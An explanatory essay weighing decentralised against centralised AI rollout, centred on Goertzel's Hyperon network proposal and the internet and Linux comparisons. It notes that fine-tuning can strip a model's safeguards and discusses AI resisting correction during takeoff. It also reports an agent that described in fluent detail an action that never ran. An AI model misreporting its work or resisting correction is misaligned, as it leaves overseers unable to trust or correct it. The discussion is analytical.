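# Decentralised or centralised rollout of advanced AI: the case for spreading it gradually, like the internet or Linux

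## What would it mean to release AI the way the internet or Linux was released?

In a decentralised rollout of artificial intelligence (AI), many independent parties can run, change and govern an AI system, and no single owner can withdraw it. In a centralised rollout, one or a few organisations hold the system and decide who may use it and how. The choice matters most for frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given time, and for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people can do.

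Advocates of decentralised AI often point to the internet and Linux as precedents. The internet is a network of networks that exchange data under common technical rules, which anyone may implement. Linux is an operating system that volunteers and companies have built together since 1991, from code that anyone may copy. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who heads SingularityNET, a project for running AI across many owners' machines, made the comparison in an early 2024 interview with Koetsier, *AGI in 3 to 8 years*. He said that "basically nobody" owns the internet or Linux, or else a great many parties do in a complicated way. He acknowledged that some big companies own far more of the internet than the average person does, but said that none owns enough to take it over or shut it down alone. He also argued that if the whole team maintaining the Linux kernel, the core of the system, disappeared,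 other programmers could form a new one. He admires the ability of both to outlast any one owner, but does not claim that ownership is equal.

### What a developer can release

A current AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training and determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights and a large enough computer can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and others use the model through the developer's online service. With an open-weight model, anyone may download, run and modify the weights, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. An open-source model also comes with enough code and information about its training data for others to study, rebuild and change it.

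The developer of a closed model sells access to it but keeps the weights private, and can cut off a customer at any time. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights, so people can run the model, modify it, copy it and share it. The developer cannot take the weights back, although users may not know how the model was trained. Open-source AI also includes the training method and data, so that someone with enough time could train a similar model from scratch. Everyone still needs computing hardware, which is very expensive for the largest models.

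In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander compares open weights to open-source software, whose makers publish the source code. Both can be copied, but nobody can read billions of weights to see what they do, as a programmer can with source code. The weights alone are also not enough to repeat the training. Anyone who has them can still fine-tune the model, which means training it further and can add skills or remove safeguards. They can also create a fork, a copy they develop separately for their own ends.

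The practical difference is that a developer can't recall a model released this way. Krikorian (2026), in *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, points out that a company's power to cut off a user comes from the contract for its online service, so it can cut off only its own customers. He counts two million open models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing them, and many are small enough to run on a laptop. Krikorian is chief technology officer of Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, but opponents of open release also argue from the fact that nobody can "unrelease" published weights.

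### Five questions inside one word

Krakovna (2016) asked in *Clopen AI* which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. A rollout can likewise be decentralised in some respects and not in others, and "decentralised" can be an answer to any of five questions about it.

The first question is who trains the system, and published knowledge does not settle it. Goertzel told Koetsier that he knew how to train a language model almost as good as GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, because the code was open, but that the hardware would cost at least tens of millions of dollars. He suspected that big companies publish their algorithms so willingly partly because they know what the rest costs. The second question is who holds copies of the weights, which determines whether anyone can take the system back. The third is whose machines run it, since a person may hold the weights and still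 have to rent a data centre to use them. The fourth is who decides what goes into the next version and which version people trust. The fifth is how fast access widens, whether to everyone on one day or group by group over months.

| Arrangement | Who trains it | Who holds copies | Whose machines run it | Who governs changes | How fast access widens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state project | A government | The government | The government's | The government | As the government chooses, perhaps never |
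| Several closed laboratories | Each laboratory | That laboratory | The laboratory's, or rented ones | The laboratory | Quickly for customers; never for the weights |
| Staged access | Usually one laboratory | The laboratory, at least at first | Usually the laboratory's | The laboratory, perhaps with outside checks | In steps, as experience and safeguards grow |
| Open weights from companies | One company | Anyone who downloads them | Anyone's with enough capacity | The company for its releases; each holder for their own copy | All at once, for each model |
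| Network with no owner | Many contributors | Many participants | The participants' | The participants, under shared rules | As the network grows |

Kimi K3 is centralised in some ways and decentralised in others. Moonshot, a Chinese company, trained it, so its training was as centralised as that of any closed model. But anyone may download it, which means that Moonshot cannot recall it and that anyone with a copy can fork it. Moonshot alone still decides what the next Kimi will be. Krikorian puts the model's size at 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which at one byte each would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Most people would therefore use it on someone else's hardware. Access to the weights also widened in a single step, so the release was hardly gradual in the usual sense.

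A single company could also spread an AI's computing over thousands of other people's machines and still make every decision itself. Goertzel told Big Think that a network of AIs could be distributed without any special technology for shared control. SingularityNET uses a blockchain, a ledger that many parties keep jointly, to decentralise the control as well. The network in the table's last row is meant to avoid control by a single company, and it also differs from a plain release of weights. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel rejects both the closed laboratory and what he calls "an uncoordinated swarm of black-box open weights".

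Unlike the other options, staged access describes how a release proceeds without specifying how open it ends up. A laboratory could widen access in steps and stop at paying customers, or continue until it publishes the weights.

Two fears lead people to favour one row or another. The first is that a few people will hold too much power. If AI becomes necessary for work, government and war, whoever controls it alone can set terms for everybody else. Alexander describes the stakes as a choice between living as "free yeomen" and as "corporate serfs". The second fear is that dangerous capabilities will spread too widely. Criminals could use a capable model to break into computers or get advice on weapons, and a careless developer could build something that no one can control. Most participants admit that both dangers exist, but they disagree about which is worse and how much reducing one makes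 the other worse.

### The idea before 2016

The case for spreading AI out began as an argument about hardware. In the mid-1990s, Goertzel proposed in *The Emergence of Global Web Intelligence* that the web could become a mind, with web pages that contain programs acting somewhat like neurons and the links between them like synapses. (Heise's *From World-Wide Web to Global Brain* dates his "WorldWideBrain" proposal to 1996.) No single computer of the day had the power to support human-level intelligence, but he thought all the computers on the web together did.

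He thought building one enormous machine looked like a poor alternative because it would fall behind as chips improved. Suppose a team sets out in 1996 to wire together 100,000 of the best chips available and needs three years to finish. If chip speed doubles every eighteen months, the best chips of 1999 are four times as fast, so the new machine matches only 25,000 of them. Three years later, it matches only 6,250 of the best chips. A network avoids this problem because its members keep replacing their own computers.

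That reasoning concerns whose machines run an AI, and Goertzel's politics had a separate source. He told Batycka, an interviewer for crypto.news, that the internet's design had struck him in the 1990s as a basis for decentralised AI, and that in 1995 he had joked about running for president for a "decentralization party". In *Ben Goertzel*, a podcast interview with Fridman (2020), he called his first system, WebMind, "quite a horrible mess" and conceded that decades of work along these lines had not yet produced an AGI. The 1996 essay had predicted that the web's next phase would arrive "within a matter of years". The powerful models that did arrive came out of large data centres, and companies paid the cost that Goertzel had hoped to avoid.

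OpenAI (2015) brought openness into the mainstream. The laboratory launched on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit with $1 billion in pledges, and declared that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Its founding statement promised less than its reputation suggests. OpenAI would "strongly" encourage researchers to publish papers and code, and would share any patents, but it made no promise about the weights of trained models. Its co-chairs went further in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy. Elon Musk said that many AIs were probably better than a few, and Sam Altman said that everything the group developed would be available to everyone. Altman expected many AIs to restrain the occasional bad actor, much as most people restrain criminals, but thought that nothing could counteract a single AI vastly more powerful than the rest.

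Alexander replied six days after the launch, in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015). He imagined an elite in 1920 so worried about one country monopolising the atomic bomb that it invents a bomb anyone can make from car parts and posts the instructions to every household. But a small mistake while building it would destroy the hemisphere. He argued that Musk and Altman had worried about who would use a powerful AI and had not considered whether anybody could control it.

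The argument then considers a race between "Dr. Good", who tests a system for as long as safety requires, and "Dr. Amoral", who skips the tests. Skipping them is faster, so Dr. Amoral would win if the two were otherwise equal. The hope is that Dr. Good will have an advantage because the best researchers will join the safer project. But if Dr. Good publishes each discovery, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon it is used.

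Alexander named two conditions that determine how bad this is. One is a hard takeoff, a sudden jump from feeble AI to AI far beyond people, which would leave no time for many owners to balance one another. The other is that AI is difficult to control, so that one with a faulty goal might resist correction. He granted that if AI instead improves slowly and obeys easily, the world probably ends up with many roughly equal AIs, the worry is who controls them, and openness makes the most sense. He still thought openness was a bad gamble. Governments can break up monopolies, and he noted that the United States mostly failed to press its advantage while it alone had nuclear weapons. The nuclear example is a single case, and that monopoly lasted four years. His stronger point was that he would prefer rule by a technology company to extinction.

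### Why computing power changed the objection

The weak point in the 2015 essay is the supercomputer. Dr. Amoral downloads the plans and "sticks them in his supercomputer", but the essay doesn't explain where he got it. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing. He wanted public opinion to turn against big secret projects.

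Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, also considered hardware but drew a different conclusion. In an internal email quoted by Willison (2024), he warned that if AI improves very suddenly (a hard takeoff) and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who has an "overwhelming amount of hardware". He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He took the "Open" in its name to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it was built, not that the company had to share the science. He still favoured sharing for the time being because it helped with recruitment.

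Alexander himself came to accept that hardware matters. In August 2026, a month after many technology companies signed an open letter for open weights, he briefly revised the old objection at the end of an essay on Astral Codex Ten. He writes that he and other critics did not yet know about "compute, training, or scaling", meaning the computing power that AI takes, the long process of producing a model, and the way models improve as developers put more into them. They had pictured AI as an algorithm that could leak and let anyone who obtained it become a frontier laboratory. In Alexander's view, someone like Dr. Amoral can download and use this year's Kimi but cannot build a better model from it.

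"Cannot improve" is a little strong, since Alexander warns in the same essay that anybody can retrain an open model to hack. Fine-tuning may make a model more dangerous without bringing its owner any closer to the frontier. The revision therefore weakens the fear of a runaway race but not of misuse. Alexander calls himself neutral, doubts that open weights will last, and expects governments to ban them after the first serious harm. He would rather wait for that than use political capital on a ban now. He is calm partly because he estimates that closed models lead the best open ones by about six months, which would give some warning of what is coming.

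All of this holds only while frontier AI needs more computing power than a careless newcomer can get. Goertzel is now trying to change that by designing AGI to run on ordinary computers in many places. If he succeeds, published plans could once again be enough to build the most capable system, and the 2015 objection would regain much of its force. He replies that a copy cut off from the shared network would be far weaker than the network.

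## What is the most developed argument for a decentralised rollout?

That reply comes from *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe*, a pair of essays Goertzel published in 2026. In Part 1 he argues that an open, shared network is the safest route to AGI. In Part 2 he proposes a way to stop people from stealing what such a network has learned.

Goertzel wrote Part 1 in response to Anthropic and OpenAI, which had recently set out what should happen once AI systems begin to improve AI. Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of slowing down or pausing. OpenAI wanted the United States to stay in the lead and defensive uses of AI to grow faster than offensive ones. Goertzel thinks each company mistook one factor for everything that determines the outcome. In his view, the effect of slowing AI down or spreading it out depends on seven conditions, which he calls hinges. He thinks decentralisation avoids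 some failures and invites others, and that one particular design gives the best odds.

He deliberately sets a low standard for success, which he calls "acatastrophe". AI systems must never wipe out humanity or do it egregious harm, whatever other aims they may have. A system could meet this standard even with alien tastes and aims, while sharing human values wouldn't guarantee it, since most of the people who have caused mass destruction shared them too. Someone has to make AI systems meet this standard under any rollout, but the choice of rollout affects who that is, who can check the result, and who can steal a copy.

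### The system behind the argument

Goertzel answers each of the seven general conditions with Hyperon, a software framework for AGI that he and colleagues around SingularityNET have been building for some years. It combines neural networks, the technology behind today's language models, with a logic engine that reasons from uncertain premises. It also uses evolutionary learning, in which the software writes many small programs, keeps the ones that work and varies them. These parts share one store of knowledge, the Atomspace, a graph whose points represent things and ideas and whose links represent the relations between them. When Shapira asked him in *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER* what modern AI lacks, Goertzel described language models as a "knowledge oracle" that the system's main loop of thought can consult.

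The ASI Alliance is building ASI Chain, the blockchain on which Hyperon would run across many owners' machines with no central controller. Noda (2026), in *ASI Alliance Chain Launch*, describes the Alliance as a 2024 merger of four cryptocurrency projects, including SingularityNET. Programmers write both Hyperon's reasoning and the chain's contracts in the same language, MeTTa. A contract here is a program that the members of a chain run jointly under agreed rules. Part 2 depends on Hyperon being able to reason through such programs.

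### The seven conditions

If the first AGI needs a supercomputer that only a few companies and states can afford, governments could find that machine and monitor or limit it, so they could choose between restricting AGI and letting it spread. Goertzel calls this hardware requirement the chokepoint. If AGI can run on scattered everyday hardware, nobody can restrict it, and the only choice left is between better and worse ways of spreading it. Goertzel chose learning methods for Hyperon that suit networks of modest computers, and concludes that decentralisation is "not a preference but a fact".

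That conclusion is premature. Goertzel writes that the chokepoint disappears in the world his architecture would create, but frontier models still come from large data centres. Someone who thinks central control is safer could reply that his project would remove that option.

Observability is whether anyone can tell what a near-AGI is doing, including whether it has quietly rewritten its own code. Goertzel uses this condition against both closed laboratories and plain open weights. The owner of a closed system can control access to it without understanding it, in which case the restrictions protect outsiders less than they seem to. Releasing the weights of the same system spreads something that nobody understands. In Hyperon, he argues, people could read the logic engine's chains of inference, query the knowledge graph and inspect the evolved programs.

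This advantage covers only part of the system. He told Shapira that OmegaClaw, an agent his team built with Hyperon's tools, still gets much of its ability from standard language models. Readable reasoning may also be less useful than an independent check. A reader of Part 1 who runs a set of AI agents commented that an agent had once reported in fluent detail an action that never ran, and that a separate check of the system's actual state caught the error.

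Takeoff is the period in which AI systems begin to improve AI faster than people can. Alexander worried in 2015 that a sudden takeoff would leave many owners no time to balance one another. Goertzel adds that being first in a gradual takeoff brings only money and status, while being first in a sudden one could mean control of the whole future, so a sudden takeoff also makes a single owner more frightening. In Part 1 Goertzel says he does not know how fast takeoff will be, and argues that improvements people can follow step by step are safer at any speed.

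Goertzel gave Shapira a more definite forecast. He expects a "massive capability increase" within six to twelve months of human-level AGI, and systems far beyond people one or two years later. A public record of each improvement would help only if somebody had time to read it and the authority to stop the next improvement. Goertzel considers this interval the most dangerous. The network would have to pass through a stage where it was barely at human level, and he told Shapira that he had not managed to prove that a system at that stage could keep good goals while modifying itself, though he had convinced himself mathematically that a highly capable system could.

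Goertzel says the crux is forkability, meaning whether one person can copy an AGI and run it alone. If so, everyone's safety depends on the worst person who does it. If the AGI works only as part of a shared network, the danger shifts to whoever governs that network. He is as firm as any advocate of closed models that plain open weights fail this test completely, because any holder can remove the safeguards.

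Hyperon's code is also open, so a thief could get it for free. But Goertzel claims the thief could not take the live network, which consists of a shared model of the world that members keep updating, a market of AI agents that use one another's services, and the identities and reputations that members have built up. He calls this advantage a soft moat, and concedes that a determined state could sometimes rebuild enough of these parts outside the network.

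The network's lead over any breakaway copy also has to grow as more people and machines join, which Goertzel calls lead-scaling. A large, well-meaning majority can then contain a small malicious group, but it has no such protection if a splinter group can get most of the power with few resources. Goertzel expects a copy to fall behind because it is a snapshot of a network that keeps learning. A closed laboratory's lead, he says, instead depends on secrecy and shrinks as spies and rivals learn its methods.

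This comparison leaves out the most capable competitors, such as OpenAI or a national project, which would train their own models and would not need to copy the network. To contain every dangerous system, the network would have to outpace those projects as well as its own breakaway copies. Closed laboratories lead today, but Goertzel expects to overtake them. When Shapira asked whether he would speed up or slow down all AI research, he chose to speed it up, because "I think I can get there before these guys anyway".

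The balance between offence and defence depends on how quickly an attack does harm, whether anyone can foresee or trace the attack, how far the harm spreads, and whether it can be remedied. Defenders can repair a hacked computer, and thousands of independent people may be better at finding software faults than one company's testers. But nobody can recall a released virus, and Goertzel concedes that no architecture makes safety easy in such cases. He imagines a group using an AGI only a tenth as intelligent as the global network to design a pathogen, then waiting out the plague in a bunker. The network's lead would not help, because the attackers need an edge in only one field, and only for a while.

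He replies that secrecy wouldn't reliably prevent this either, because of espionage and reverse engineering. He allows two exceptions, which he considers extreme: a global surveillance regime, and an AGI that needs huge facilities and that nobody ever learns to shrink. Frontier AI does need huge facilities at present, but it is much harder to believe that nobody will ever learn to shrink it, so the second exception gives central control an advantage for some years at most.

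The last condition, stewardship, is that the people in charge want what is good for others and are competent enough to achieve it. Goertzel argues that safety comes second for both companies and states, because a company ultimately serves its shareholders and a state serves its own dominance. A laboratory may train a model to favour defence, but the customer, possibly an army, decides what to use it for. A network would pursue some blend of its participants' aims, which he thinks is closer to the general good. Whether it is closer depends on who takes part. People who have tokens, computers or technical skills are a wider group than a board of directors, but they are still a small part of humanity.

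Goertzel combines the conditions into one argument. If there is no chokepoint, AI will spread regardless of what anyone prefers. If nobody can usefully copy the network, the main problem is how to govern it. If the network also keeps its lead, it can contain attackers wherever defence is possible, and the result is a superintelligence governed by many people under constitutional limits. He doesn't give probabilities for these steps.

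Two of them are also in tension. The chokepoint disappears only if AGI is cheap to run, while the moat holds only if AGI is weak when run alone. Both can be true if what the network has learned is scarce and the machines it runs on are not. But learned knowledge is normally easy to copy, as open weights show.

### Making the network hard to copy

Goertzel, in *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 2*, tries to make that knowledge hard to copy. He concentrates on inference control, the part of a logic engine that chooses the next step of reasoning. If an engine has a thousand possible steps at every point, a ten-step argument can go 10^30 different ways, and nearly all of them are useless. He considers choosing well the hardest part of logic-based AI, and thinks a system has to learn it from experience. At first the engine reasons slowly and badly, then it finds patterns in the choices that worked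 and uses them to guide its next attempt.

Patterns from biology and finance can merge into more general ones, so a network with experience in many fields should reason better than a copy with experience in only one. Someone could still steal the merged patterns, so Goertzel proposes never storing them whole in one place.

The method relies on secret sharing, which splits a number into pieces that are useless alone. For example, someone whose secret is 42 picks a random slope, say 7, and draws the line y = 42 + 7x. They give one person the point (1, 49), another (2, 56) and a third (3, 63). Any two of these people can recover the secret. Between (1, 49) and (2, 56) the line rises by 7, so at x = 0 its height is 49 − 7 = 42. Someone with only one point can't tell which of the endless lines through it is the right one.

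This simple version leaks a little information. If everyone knows that the secret and the slope are whole numbers, the holder of (2, 56) can work out that the secret is even. Real schemes prevent this by using finite-field arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round at a chosen prime, as hours do on a clock. If the prime is 101, each secret from 0 to 100 fits the share with exactly one slope, so one share reveals nothing about the secret. Designers can require more shares by using a curve, such as a parabola, which takes three points to recover.

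People can also calculate with secrets that none of them knows. Suppose the same three people hold shares of a second secret, 10, on the line y = 10 + 3x, so their new shares are 13, 16 and 19. Each person adds their two shares, giving totals of 62, 72 and 82. These totals lie on the line y = 52 + 10x, so any two people can recover 52, the sum of the secrets, without anyone having seen the 42 or the 10. To multiply secrets, the holders have to exchange messages, and long calculations require a great many. This is a form of secure computation, which the Stanford Emerging Technology Review describes as cryptography that lets several parties contribute inputs to a joint function.

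In Goertzel's scheme, each member of the network holds shares of a secret, the inference controller. When an AI agent needs its next instruction, enough members compute it together. They reveal only that narrow instruction, such as where to send a question, how much weight to give a conclusion, or whether to refuse the task. The controller never exists in readable form on any machine, so there is no readable copy to steal. Goertzel calls this "cryptographic laterality" because the reasoning depends on many machines side by side.

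Computing this way takes a lot of resources, so Goertzel would reserve it for a thin layer that handles important choices. Public knowledge and ordinary reasoning would stay in the open, and members would keep private data on their own machines. A further layer would keep records for audit and human review.

The more dangerous a task, the more members would have to cooperate on it. A trivial question would need none. A task that draws on biology, chemistry and security might need a minimum number of reputable members from each field, along with independent validators and a governing group. Those members would also have to be necessary to the reasoning because, as Goertzel points out, a record can list many machines when only one did the work.

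His aim can be written as Fork(W) < θ < Cap(W). Cap(W) is the capability of the whole network. Fork(W) is the most dangerous capability that an attacker could extract or rebuild with a given budget and time, and θ is the level at which a detached system could contribute to a catastrophe. The attacker may use anything that runs, including public code and an imitation of the controller, so cryptography only partly ensures that Fork(W) stays below θ. If θ is low for bioweapons, as his example of the bunker suggests, an attacker might reach it using the public parts of Hyperon, without the controller.

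Goertzel also argues that this security need not make the system much less capable. If several ways of reasoning are almost equally good and one of them is hard to steal, the network can choose that one and lose very little capability. The logic is sound, but it assumes that a hard-to-steal method is among the best. Only building the system and comparing it with simpler designs could show whether it is.

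### Where the scheme could fail

Goertzel calls distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, "the real remaining attack". Secret sharing stops a thief from copying the controller but not from watching what it does and training an imitation. He proposes to limit and monitor queries, and to make the controller depend on conditions that change constantly, so that an imitation soon goes out of date. Limiting and monitoring queries is difficult because a network meant for everyone has to answer many of them, and an attacker can spread queries over many accounts that look like ordinary users. The whole scheme depends on how much an imitator could learn on a realistic budget, which has to be tested by experiment.

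Fake identities are a more direct threat. In the example with three shares, one person who signs up under two names can recover the secret alone. Goertzel accepts that a quorum, the minimum number of members who must take part, gives no protection if an attacker can fill it with fake members. The network would need a reliable way to know who its members are and how far to trust them. That is difficult without a central body to issue identities, and such a body would restore some of the control that decentralisation is supposed to remove.

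A second problem with thresholds is that members can block the system as well as steal from it. If a controller needs 70 of 100 members, any 31 who leave or refuse can stop it. Lowering the threshold makes blocking harder but theft easier.

He also concedes that the network would lack full protection early on, before it had accumulated much secret-shared experience. Anyone who copied it then would keep the copy. The copy might not matter later if the network pulled ahead fast enough, but that depends on the unproven claim about lead-scaling. If takeoff is as quick as he told Shapira he expects, the unprotected period could also overlap with the most dangerous one.

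Large token holders, or "whales", could take over the network without breaking any cryptography. In Part 1 Goertzel admits that they can capture systems that allocate votes by wealth, and calls the problem unsolved. He wants to give weight to reputation and put constitutional limits on what the majority can do. The safeguards listed for ASI Chain in a DL News interview include time locks, which delay changes so that people can object, and delegated proof of stake, in which token holders vote for the operators who run the chain, usually in proportion to their holdings. That voting system is close to the one he warns about, so preventing capture would depend heavily on the strength of the other limits.

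Finally, Goertzel writes that "non-forkability is not non-abusability": a properly authorised group can put a harmful request to the network, and the cryptography will not stop it. He would add screening, refusals, monitoring and some means of redress. Closed laboratories already use several of these safeguards, and both kinds of rollout face much the same problem here.

He concedes all five weaknesses: distillation, fake identities, the early period, capture by the wealthy and misuse by authorised groups. He also mentions that a single careless debugging log could expose the protected controller. But he considers the weak points of centralised control "much worse". The essays support this with arguments about the motives of companies and states, but give no estimate of how likely either kind of failure is.

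The two parts also partly conflict. Goertzel recommends Hyperon in Part 1 because people can see how it thinks, but in Part 2 he hides the policy that steers its most important reasoning from everyone, including the members who run it. The audit layer partly remedies this, since reviewers could check who took part in a decision and receive proofs of selected facts about the hidden data. But they would be checking records of a policy they could not read, much like an outside auditor at a closed laboratory.

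### What exists so far

In November 2025 the ASI Alliance unveiled a first test version of Hyperon and a DevNet, an early version of ASI Chain. Developers could use the DevNet to create accounts, move assets in a test environment and try out applications, IT Brief UK reported. According to BlockEden.xyz's *ASI Alliance's ASI:Chain DevNet* (2026), the Alliance planned a public test network for 2026 and the main network for late 2026 or early 2027. Noda used the phrase "Goes Live" for the merged project in a March 2026 headline, but the chain she described was still the DevNet.

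Hyperon is further along as software than as a worldwide network. Goertzel told Shapira that after three years of work its infrastructure "now basically works", and that his team was moving a couple of decades of older prototypes onto it. *MeTTa Optimal Reduction Kernel*, by the developers of Hyperon's new graph-processing engine, says the engine could make important tasks thousands to millions of times faster, but this speedup has not yet been measured. Other components spread the knowledge graph over many machines, and Goertzel says in Part 2 that his team is still debugging, scaling and connecting them. The idea of secret-sharing the controller was about a week old when he wrote that essay, and he had only begun on the mathematics.

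OmegaClaw gives some evidence that the approach is useful on a small scale. It remembers what it did and why, and Goertzel told Shapira that it turned out more capable than he thought he had made it. He added that the gains do not necessarily show up on benchmarks, and said that ChatGPT did not lead the benchmarks at first either. He may be right, but outsiders have little to check. The whole argument also depends on the claim that a thousand owners' machines would reason better together than a stolen copy would alone. That was still a prediction in mid-2026, and a good memory in one agent doesn't show that it is true.

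Goertzel acknowledges that he is building what he recommends. SingularityNET set aside tokens to pay developers, and at the time of the debate Shapira put the market value of the Alliance's token at $541 million. Goertzel is also starting OpenBGI, a paired company and non-profit that would sell access to Hyperon-based systems. In his example, a professional pays $500 a month, which the system converts into tokens behind the scenes. In Part 2 he expects the network's main creators to hold a privileged position for a while and to profit from it.

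None of this makes his argument wrong, and the heads of closed laboratories have more money at stake in the opposite conclusion. But it matters for stewardship, because the people who would write the network's constitution are among those whose power it is supposed to limit. He doesn't expect to raise as much money as OpenAI or Anthropic. He told Shapira that his side would have to build "like Linux has done", with a large community of open-source developers and the processors in everyone's phones and laptops.

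## How well do the comparisons with the internet and Linux hold?

Linux shows that a large, loosely organised community can build something much of the world depends on. But both Linux and the internet depended on particular technical and legal choices, and on steady money from governments or companies. Releasing them to the public was not enough on its own to make them decentralised. How much we can learn from them about AI depends on whether AI has similar features.

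### How the internet spread

The internet grew out of ARPANET, a network that the US Defense Department's research agency started in 1969 with four sites. The agency paid for the network and decided which universities and laboratories could join. In 1983 it moved ARPANET to TCP/IP, the rules that computers on the internet still use to exchange data. The National Science Foundation, which funds American research, later built a faster backbone for universities and kept most commercial traffic off it until the 1990s. It closed that backbone in 1995, when private companies were ready to carry its traffic.

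For its first two decades, the internet had open technical rules but restricted membership. This looks more like staged access than like publishing a model's weights for everyone at once. The internet spread gradually partly because public funders controlled who could join and partly because computers and long-distance lines were expensive.

The design still suited many owners. Anyone could write software that followed the protocols, and each network managed itself but agreed to pass traffic to the others. The network did little except deliver packets (small blocks of data), and the computers at its edges did the rest. So Tim Berners-Lee could launch the web in 1991 without asking any network operator to change anything. Nottingham, an engineer who works on internet standards, calls this freedom "permissionless innovation" in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards* (2023).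 He thinks the lack of any single point of control arguably helped the internet spread so widely.

Some parts of the internet had to stay centralised. Two computers can't share an address, and a website's name has to lead to the same place everywhere, so somebody has to keep a master list. ICANN, a body with representatives of governments, operators and users, oversees the list of names. Goertzel's remark that "basically nobody" owns the internet is true of the network as a whole but less true of these functions.

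### How Linux spread

Linus Torvalds was a 21-year-old student in Helsinki when he announced Linux in August 1991 as "just a hobby", as Cyber Security News reports in *Linux Turns 35*. In January 1992, according to OraCore's *Linux Kernel*, he moved it to version 2 of the GNU General Public License. The licence lets anyone copy, change and sell the code, but those who distribute a changed version must offer its source code on the same terms. A company can therefore keep its changes secret only if it uses them in-house.

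Torvalds also stopped handling every change himself. A file from January 1996 lists three maintainers, including him, while the one for version 5.8 in 2020 lists 1,501, according to the Linux Foundation's *2020 Linux Kernel History Report*. Each maintainer looks after one part of the kernel, such as the code for sound cards, reviews the changes developers propose, and passes the good ones up to Torvalds. He accepts new features during a two-week window, and the developers then publish a test version every week until they think the kernel is stable.

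Companies pay for most of this work. In *Development statistics for 6.19*, Corbet (2026) counted 14,344 changes by 2,141 developers in the version that Torvalds released in February 2026. He identified 227 employers, of which Intel contributed the most changes (11.1%). Only 3.9% of the changes came under "none", the label for volunteers (Linux Foundation, *The Top 10 Developers and Companies Contributing to the Linux Kernel*). Unpaid developers had made 14.6% of contributions in 2012 and 7.7% in 2016 (The Register, 2016). Corbet could not identify the employer behind another 9.8% of the changes, but even if all of those developers were unpaid, paid developers still wrote about 86%.

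Control over what goes into the Linux kernel is more concentrated than the writing of its code. Maintainers sign each patch they accept from someone else. In Corbet's figures, twenty people account for about 47% of these signatures. Staff at Meta, Google, Intel and Arm account for about 40%.

Linux is decentralised in the sense that no company dominates it and anyone who dislikes its direction can take the code and leave. Torvalds can refuse a patch, but he can't stop a company from shipping its own version that includes it. The replacement kernel team that Goertzel imagines would have the code and the legal right to continue. Version 6.19 alone had 333 first-time contributors, but experienced reviewers would be harder to replace. Corbet found that of 5,424 people who first contributed between 2019 and 2022, 36% never contributed to another version, while 32% took part in at least four.

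### Where AI differs

The following table compares what made the two systems decentralised with the situation in AI.

| Feature | In the internet or Linux | In AI today | How close is the match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open protocols | Anyone can build software that works with everyone else's | Many models share file formats and ways of sending requests, but two models don't join up as two networks do | Partial |
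| Independent networks | Each network has its own management and gains by connecting | Many hosts can run the same open-weight model, but gain little by connecting | Partial |
| Intelligence at the edges | The network moves data, and users' computers do the rest | Small models run on laptops, while the largest need data centres | Good for small models only |
| Slow growth | Public funders widened access over two decades | Anyone can download an open-weight model on the day of release | Poor |
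| Licence | Anyone may copy and change Linux, but must share the source of versions they distribute | Many open-weight licences allow copying and changes without a duty to share improvements | Good for copying, poor for sharing back |
| Public review | Reviewers can read the code and trace a fault to a line | Outsiders can test a model but can't read its weights as they read code | Poor |
| Maintainers | People from many employers merge changes into one system | One company usually decides what goes into its next model | Poor |
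| Cost of building | Anyone can rebuild the kernel on a home computer | Copying a model is cheap, but training a frontier model is very expensive | Poor |
| Repairs | Owners can install a fix and usually want it | Holders can ignore a safer version, and people who misuse a model have reason to | Partial |

The biggest difference between open-weight models and Linux is in how well outsiders can review them. *Openness Made All of This Possible* (2026), from the Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for open-source software, argues that anyone can examine and test open weights, including government evaluators. It adds that restricting Chinese models would hide them from American researchers while leaving them available to everyone else. Open weights do have an advantage over closed models, since outsiders can run any test they like and study what happens inside the network. But a test shows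 only how a model responds to the inputs someone thought to try, whereas a programmer reading source code can also see what a program would do in a situation that has never come up.

Publishing more than the weights would only partly close this gap. In an essay for The Blaze (2026), the engineer Stephen Pimentel gives OLMo, a series of models from the research institute Ai2, as an example of open-source AI in the strict sense. Researchers can use OLMo's training data and code to investigate where a model learned something, but its weights are as hard to interpret as any other model's.

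Linux can also incorporate its users' improvements more easily than an open model can. When someone fixes a fault in the kernel, a maintainer can merge a few lines, and every later version includes them. If a user fine-tunes an open model to write better Welsh, the company that released it could add the user's Welsh texts to the training data for its next model. People also sometimes average the weights of closely related models. Neither method is as simple or dependable as merging a patch, and a permissive licence doesn't require the user to share the improvement.

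The Open Source Initiative replies that improvements "flow in every direction", with researchers in one country publishing a technique and others elsewhere refining it within weeks. It also points out that even closed laboratories train their models with open-source software. This supports the comparison well for research and tools, where people build on one another's work much as they do in Linux, but much less well for the models themselves, which are what a decentralised rollout would release.

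Open models also differ from Linux in how they are funded. The programmer Eric Raymond contrasted the "cathedral", in which a small group builds software in private, with the "bazaar" of open development. Pimentel argues that today's open models come from cathedrals that use the bazaar to distribute them, and he cites a reported funding round of more than $7 billion for the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek. Companies pay for Linux too, but they share the cost of one system, and each can use what the others have paid for. If Intel left, the other 226 known employers could continue developing it. If Moonshot closed, people would still have their copies of Kimi K3, but there would be no shared project to produce the next model.

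OLMo comes closer to the Linux model, but Pimentel places it near the bottom of the capability rankings. Linux runs on every machine on the TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers, according to Cyber Security News. So far, the most open way of building AI hasn't produced the most capable systems.

### Do many eyes find the bugs?

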